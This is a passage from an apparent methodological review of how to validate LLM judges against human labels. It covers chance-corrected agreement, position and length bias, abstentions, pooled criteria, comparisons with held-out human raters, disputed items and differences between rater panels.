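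The changes in rank between benchmarks are weaker evidence. Llama 3.3 70B falls from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, but its MT-Bench kappa is only 0.024 above that of the twelfth-placed judge. The sampling error on MT-Bench is about ±0.03, even before accounting for the many comparisons that share a question. Llama's low position on JudgeBench is therefore much more certain than its high position on MT-Bench. The paper also says that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are in the top three on every benchmark, but its table has Claude fourth on RewardBench.

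Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can give nearly identical verdicts on every run and still be unreliable. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. But it changed its verdict on 19 percent of pairs in MT-Bench and 37 percent in JudgeBench when the two answers swapped places. Its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.289. This finding does not depend on how the researchers handled human ties, because it compares the judge only with itself.

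From these results they derive a minimum protocol for validating a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main one.
2. Show each pair in both orders and measure how far the rate of choosing the first answer is from one half.
3. Repeat the test at least three times, at temperature 0 (the setting with the least randomness) and without reusing stored responses.
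4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, check that the position bias from step 2 is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These steps are sensible, but the first works only if both figures cover the same items, and the second also needs a rule for ties. A judge with no position preference that declares a tie on 20 percent of comparisons would choose the first answer 40 percent of the time, so its measured bias would be 0.10.

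Something similar may have affected the published values. If every verdict names a winner, a pair on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders adds one vote for each position. Only pairs on which its choice changes with the order can create a bias, so the bias is at most half the share of those pairs. For Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench, that limit is about 0.095, but the paper reports a bias of 0.192.

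### Ties, refusals and abstentions

A worked example from Rao and Callison-Burch shows how much the result depends on items that do not fit a yes/no label. A person and a judge each mark 100 items "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess".

| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Judge: cannot assess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: met** | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| **Human: unmet** | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| **Human: cannot assess** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
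| **Total** | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

The earlier discussion of this example gave the agreement under three ways of handling "cannot assess". The next table adds chance agreement, kappa and a fourth way, which drops an item only if the person abstained. Norman and colleagues define their agreement figure for ties this way.

| Handling of "cannot assess" | Items | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
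|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drop if either abstained** | 70 | 71.4% | 51.0% | 0.42 |
| **Drop if the human abstained** | 80 | 62.5% | 44.5% | 0.32 |
| **Count as "unmet"** | 100 | 70.0% | 50.5% | 0.39 |
| **Keep as a third label** | 100 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 0.37 |

Two papers could both say that they "excluded abstentions" and report agreement nine points apart from the same judgments.

Each row is valid for some purpose. If a team sends every item on which the judge abstains to a person, it needs to know how the judge performs on the remaining items and what share of all items they make up. If its software treats an abstention as a fail, it should count abstentions as "unmet". Rao and Callison-Burch warn that results calculated without abstentions apply to all items only if raters abstain at random, which is unlikely when hard items cause the abstentions. They recommend reporting the abstention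 rate as a separate result. A kappa of 0.7 with 40 percent of items missing is not comparable to one with 5 percent missing.

Combining figures from different rows gives a false chance level. If a paper dropped abstentions when computing agreement (71.4 percent) but kept them when computing kappa (0.37), a reader would calculate chance agreement of about 55 percent, which is higher than the true value in any row. That result looks plausible, so plausibility does not prove that the two figures were computed on the same basis. An impossible or very unlikely result, as on RewardBench and MT-Bench, does show a mismatch. It is safest to look for the number of items behind each figure and to distrust the calculation if the paper gives only one of these numbers.

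The agreement rate and the kappa also have to be based on the same human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83 percent of items but with the majority of experts on only 51 percent. Matching at least one expert is an easier test with a higher chance level. If two experts use "yes" and "no" equally often and disagree on 30 percent of items, a judge that ignores the items will match at least one of them 65 percent of the time. Using the 83 percent in the formula with a kappa based on the majority label would produce a meaningless chance level.

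## Why beating chance is not enough

Agreement above chance shows that a grader's verdicts are related to the human labels, but the relation can be trivial. A grader can beat chance by recognising which rubric criterion it is scoring, which model wrote an answer or which of two answers is longer, without judging how good the answers are.

### Pooling criteria with different pass rates

Pooling rubric criteria can make a grader that ignores the answers look excellent, as the earlier example with pass rates of 90 and 10 percent showed. The effect is larger if people pass 95 percent of answers on one criterion and 5 percent on the other. A grader that guesses at those rates agrees with people on 90.5 percent of answers for each criterion, which is the chance level, so kappa is zero. Pooling the two criteria lowers chance agreement to 50 percent and raises kappa to 0.81.

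The pooled kappa is arithmetically correct. The grader's verdicts do depend on people's, because both follow the criterion. Excess agreement is twice a covariance, and the covariance over pooled groups has two parts:

pooled excess = average excess within groups + 2 Cov(h_k, g_k)

Here h_k and g_k are the human and grader pass rates in group k. In the example, the first part is zero and the second is 2 × 0.45², or 40.5 percentage points. Pooling can also make a good grader look worse if the grader is strict on the criteria where people are lenient.

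The remedy is to calculate chance agreement within each group and average the results, weighted by the number of items in each group. In the example, this gives a chance agreement of 90.5 percent and a kappa of zero.

The right groups depend on how the team will use the verdicts. To know whether an answer meets a particular criterion, the team should calculate chance within that criterion. To pick the best of several answers to a prompt, it should calculate chance within each prompt. The same applies to comparing models, because a grader that recognised each model's style and guessed "pass" at that model's usual rate would rank familiar models correctly but would not detect an improvement in a new version of one.

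An overall figure can also hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three LLM judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. Their kappas on the seven individual criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

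### Rules that ignore the content

A grader should also beat any simple rule that could replace it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two such rules against human labels. On LFQA, a set of answers to questions from a Reddit forum, one rule used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer. For each criterion, it gave the most common human score for that source.

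| | LFQA | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 71.6% | 39.2% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 67.4% | 54.6% |
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | 65.0% | 46.8% |
| **Rule that knows only the source** | 68.1% | – |
| **Most common score for each criterion** | 61.1% | 60.0% |

On LFQA, no judge's exact agreement with people differed significantly from the source rule's. On HelpSteer2, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, all three judges did worse than a rule that always gave the most common score. (Both rules have a slight advantage, because Rao and Callison-Burch fitted them to the same answers.)

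The judges still outperformed the source rule on LFQA when near misses received partial credit, with kappas between 0.43 and 0.51 compared with 0.28. But these kappas combine both sources, so they don't show how well a judge separates good ChatGPT answers from bad ones. Calculating chance agreement separately for each source would show this, because the source rule gives every answer from the same source the same score, so its agreement within each source equals chance.

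Another obvious rule for choosing between two answers is to pick the longer one. The documentation of *AlpacaEval*, an automatic evaluator of chatbots, includes this rule among the graders it compares with human votes on about 650 instructions, with four votes per instruction.

| | Agreement with most people | Rank correlation with people, nine models |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4, AlpacaEval's prompt** | 69.2% | 0.97 |
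| **One person** | 65.7% | 1 by definition |
| **Longer answer** | 62.2% | 0.27 |
| **ChatGPT** | 57.3% | 0.72 |

A coin toss would get 50 percent, so the length rule achieves 12 of GPT-4's 19 points above that. It also agrees with people more often than ChatGPT does. Yet it ranks the nine models far worse than either, so even a rule that beats a grader on individual answers may be a poor substitute for it. (Nine models are too few for a precise rank correlation.)

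A team can build the length rule into chance agreement by relabeling the two answers "longer" and "shorter", since "first" and "second" are arbitrary names. The length rule then gives every pair the same label, so its kappa is zero. If people choose the longer answer 62 percent of the time and GPT-4 chooses it 68 percent of the time, chance agreement is about 54 percent. GPT-4's kappa falls only from 0.38 to about 0.33, so most of its advantage over a coin toss does not come from a general preference for longer answers.

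How well the length rule of always picking the longer response does depends on the criterion. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tests twelve judges on twelve criteria, people preferred the longer response in 51 percent of comparisons on one criterion and 77 percent on another. A judge with 70 percent agreement would do much better than the length rule on the first and worse on the second. On average, judges preferred the longer response 65 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people. When people called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer response 69 percent of the time.

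A rule can also combine several features. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) used nine scores for each answer, including grammar, completeness and factuality, to predict which of two long answers people would prefer. A simple regression on the scores did about as well as leading LLM judges. Language models supplied some of the scores, so the comparison is less damaging to the judges than it seems.

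### Agreement between people

Agreement between people shows roughly how much agreement a task allows, but a grader can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each person labels 90 percent of items correctly, the two labels are equally common, and people's errors are independent. Two people then agree on 82 percent of items, while a grader that is always correct agrees with each person on 90 percent.

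| | Agreement with one person | Agreement with the majority of three people |
|---|---|---|
| **Another person** | 82.0% | 87.8% |
| **Perfect grader** | 90.0% | 97.2% |

Two people agree on only 82 percent of items because either can be wrong. A perfect grader would agree with one person more often, since only the person would make mistakes.

The table also shows how much a grader's agreement rate rises when it is compared with a combined label instead of one person's label. A grader exactly as good as one person, with independent errors, would match the majority on 87.8 percent of items. Two people agree with each other on 82 percent, so the grader would appear better than a person when it is not.

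*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that an LLM judge of arguments matched the majority vote of human participants 72 percent of the time, while pairs of people agreed 56 percent of the time. Under the simple model above, people who agree 56 percent of the time would each match the majority vote of a large group about 67 percent of the time. With both compared to a majority vote, the judge's lead would be 5 points instead of 16.

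He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made a fairer comparison on three sets of human ratings from software engineering. They held out each person in turn and measured that person's agreement with the median rating of the others. For ratings of how well commit messages explain the reason for a code change, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.75 (Krippendorff's alpha). Agreement among people was 0.69, so GPT-4 seemed better than a person, but held-out people scored 0.78.

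The best judges from the original studies did worse than held-out people in all nine comparisons by He and colleagues, although the gap was not always significant. Newer models did not consistently close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat the original study's judge in at most four of the nine comparisons.

Comparing every pair of raters is another fair method. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with individual annotators on 86.7 percent of labels (kappa 0.71), while pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9 percent (kappa 0.76). With only 90 items, the human kappa has a sampling error of about 0.14 either way, so the judge could be clearly worse than a person or slightly better.

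*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used the pairwise method on a much larger scale. In the study, 54 language models scored 1,994 answers against a reference answer, and three experts scored the same answers. The average kappa between two experts was 0.801. To reach the top tier, a model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 models achieved. Its mean kappa with the experts then had to be close to the experts' kappas with each other, or higher. The study measured this distance in standard deviations of the three expert kappas.

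Twenty-seven judges reached the top tier. Han and colleagues call 23 of them "human-like" because they were within one standard deviation of the human mean. They call the other four, which had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, "super-consistent" because they were more than one standard deviation above that mean.

These categories are less distinct than their names suggest. A kappa of 0.813 is only 0.012 above the human figure, or about one standard error with this many answers. GPT-4.5 counts as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while another model counts as super-consistent with a slightly lower kappa of 0.804. The published distances also fit a human mean of about 0.78 better than 0.801, and only five of the 27 judges exceed 0.801. A standard deviation based on only three kappas is also a weak basis for the categories. If one expert had been careless, the three kappas would have varied more, and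 worse judges could have qualified as human-like.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test of whether a grader can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, and for categorical labels it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, count how many of the remaining annotators the grader matches and how many the left-out annotator matches.
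3. Calculate the share of items on which the grader does at least as well as the left-out annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract a penalty, ε, from the annotator's share, because human labels cost more. Use a paired t-test to see whether the grader's share is significantly larger than the result.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests.
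6. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. Closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than open ones and passed on eight of the datasets.

The test fairly compares the grader and a person with the same people, but a grader that ignores the items can still pass if the labels are lopsided. Suppose three annotators agree on all of 100 answers, passing 95 and failing five, and the grader passes everything. It ties with each annotator on 95 answers and loses on five, so it does at least as well as the annotator on 95 percent of answers, while the annotator does at least as well as the grader on 100 percent. A penalty of 0.1 lowers the annotator's share to 90 percent, which the grader has to beat. The t-test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for each annotator, so the grader wins against all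 three, even after the correction. A team with unbalanced labels should use the modified version of the test that Calderon and colleagues offer for them.

A judge can also pass more easily when people disagree a lot with each other. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to the grading of German law exams. Two judges from different providers passed when grading human-written solutions, and the study's main judge had a kappa of 0.60 with human grades. But law graders set a low standard of consistency. In an earlier study by Hufeld, 23 people graded the same 15 exams, and the highest and lowest grades for an exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

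A grader can match the human majority better than one person does and still make errors that a panel of people would not. In *AlpacaEval*, a single GPT-4 vote differed from the majority of GPT-4's other votes 15 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for people. But the majority of GPT-4's votes differed from the human majority on 28 percent of instructions. Adding people to a panel reduces their random errors, whereas running GPT-4 more often would not remove this difference.

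A rule that never reads the answers can also beat a person on raw agreement. On LFQA, one rater matched the rounded average of the others on 55.4 percent of scores, below the source rule's 68.1 percent. By kappa, the rater does better, at 0.39 to the rule's 0.28. Human agreement therefore needs a correction for chance as much as the grader's does. He and colleagues propose a score that is 0 for a random scorer that uses the human label rates and 1 for a grader that matches the level of agreement among people.

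### Items that people dispute

An overall agreement score combines clear items with disputed ones. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) separates them. In MNLI, one of its datasets, five people labelled each item for whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among these people, and between their majority label and Claude 3 Sonnet's majority label over repeated runs.

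| Items | Share | Among people | Majority and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| **All five people agree** | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| **Four agree** | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| **Fewer agree** | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, Claude seems to agree with people as well as they agree with each other. But its agreement is lower than theirs on items where people are unanimous and higher on disputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create the illusion that the judge approximates the human majority.

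Sorting items by how much people agree on them biases the comparison between the grader and people. If two people disagree on a yes/no item, any third label must match one of them, so even a random labeller agrees with them more than they agree with each other. On unanimous items the bias runs against the grader, because people agree perfectly by definition. If each person is right 90 percent of the time, as assumed earlier, a new person would match the unanimous label on only about 90 percent of items. A human in Claude's place would therefore have shown some of the same shortfall on those items.

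He and colleagues checked this for disputed items by putting a person in the judge's place. On the code summaries that people disputed most, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat people at judging whether the content was adequate. Its apparent lead over two of the people was 0.26 in alpha for Java and 0.30 for Python. When a third person took its place, that person's apparent lead over the same two people on the same summaries was larger, at 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python.

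With enough raters, one group can sort the items and another can supply the labels for the comparison. On disputed commit messages, He and colleagues found that GPT-4 had an apparent lead of 0.24 over agreement among people at judging the explanations. The lead fell to 0.06, which was not significant, when they compared GPT-4 with held-out people, and to 0.03 when they also used separate groups to sort and label the items.

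### Items with several defensible labels

People can also disagree because more than one label is reasonable. A comment may be toxic under one reading of the instructions and harmless under another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing raters to choose one label in such cases can make a good judge look bad.

Suppose 40 percent of comments could reasonably be labeled either toxic or not toxic, and people and a judge agree on which comments these are. When forced to choose, people answer "not toxic" and the judge answers "toxic". They agree on every clear comment, so measured agreement is 60 percent. A second judge gets a fifth of the clear comments wrong but labels the unclear ones as people do. Its measured agreement is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 88 percent. Yet a moderator who wants to remove anything that could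 reasonably count as toxic would be much better off with the first judge.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every label that could reasonably apply. They compared this method with forced choices for eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh under forced choices. When the comparison allowed several labels, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30 percent less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's.

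Collecting more forced choices would not solve the problem. Guerdan and colleagues prove that we cannot determine from forced choices which sets of labels raters found reasonable, unless the instructions specify how to answer when several labels apply. In a yes/no task, adding a "maybe" option for comments that could go either way would be enough.

### Which people supplied the labels

A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people they are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries for qualities such as coherence and relevance. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the average ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores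 did. The cause of the split is unclear because the experts, unlike the crowdworkers, saw each other's scores before a second round of rating.

A check of human agreement would not have revealed a problem with the crowdworkers, because one crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others. But the crowd's average ratings hardly differed among the 16 systems that wrote the summaries. The choice of system explained about 1 percent of the variance in those averages, no more than it would with random labels. For the experts, it explained 18 to 34 percent. A grader that matched the crowdworkers perfectly would therefore not help in deciding which system writes better summaries.
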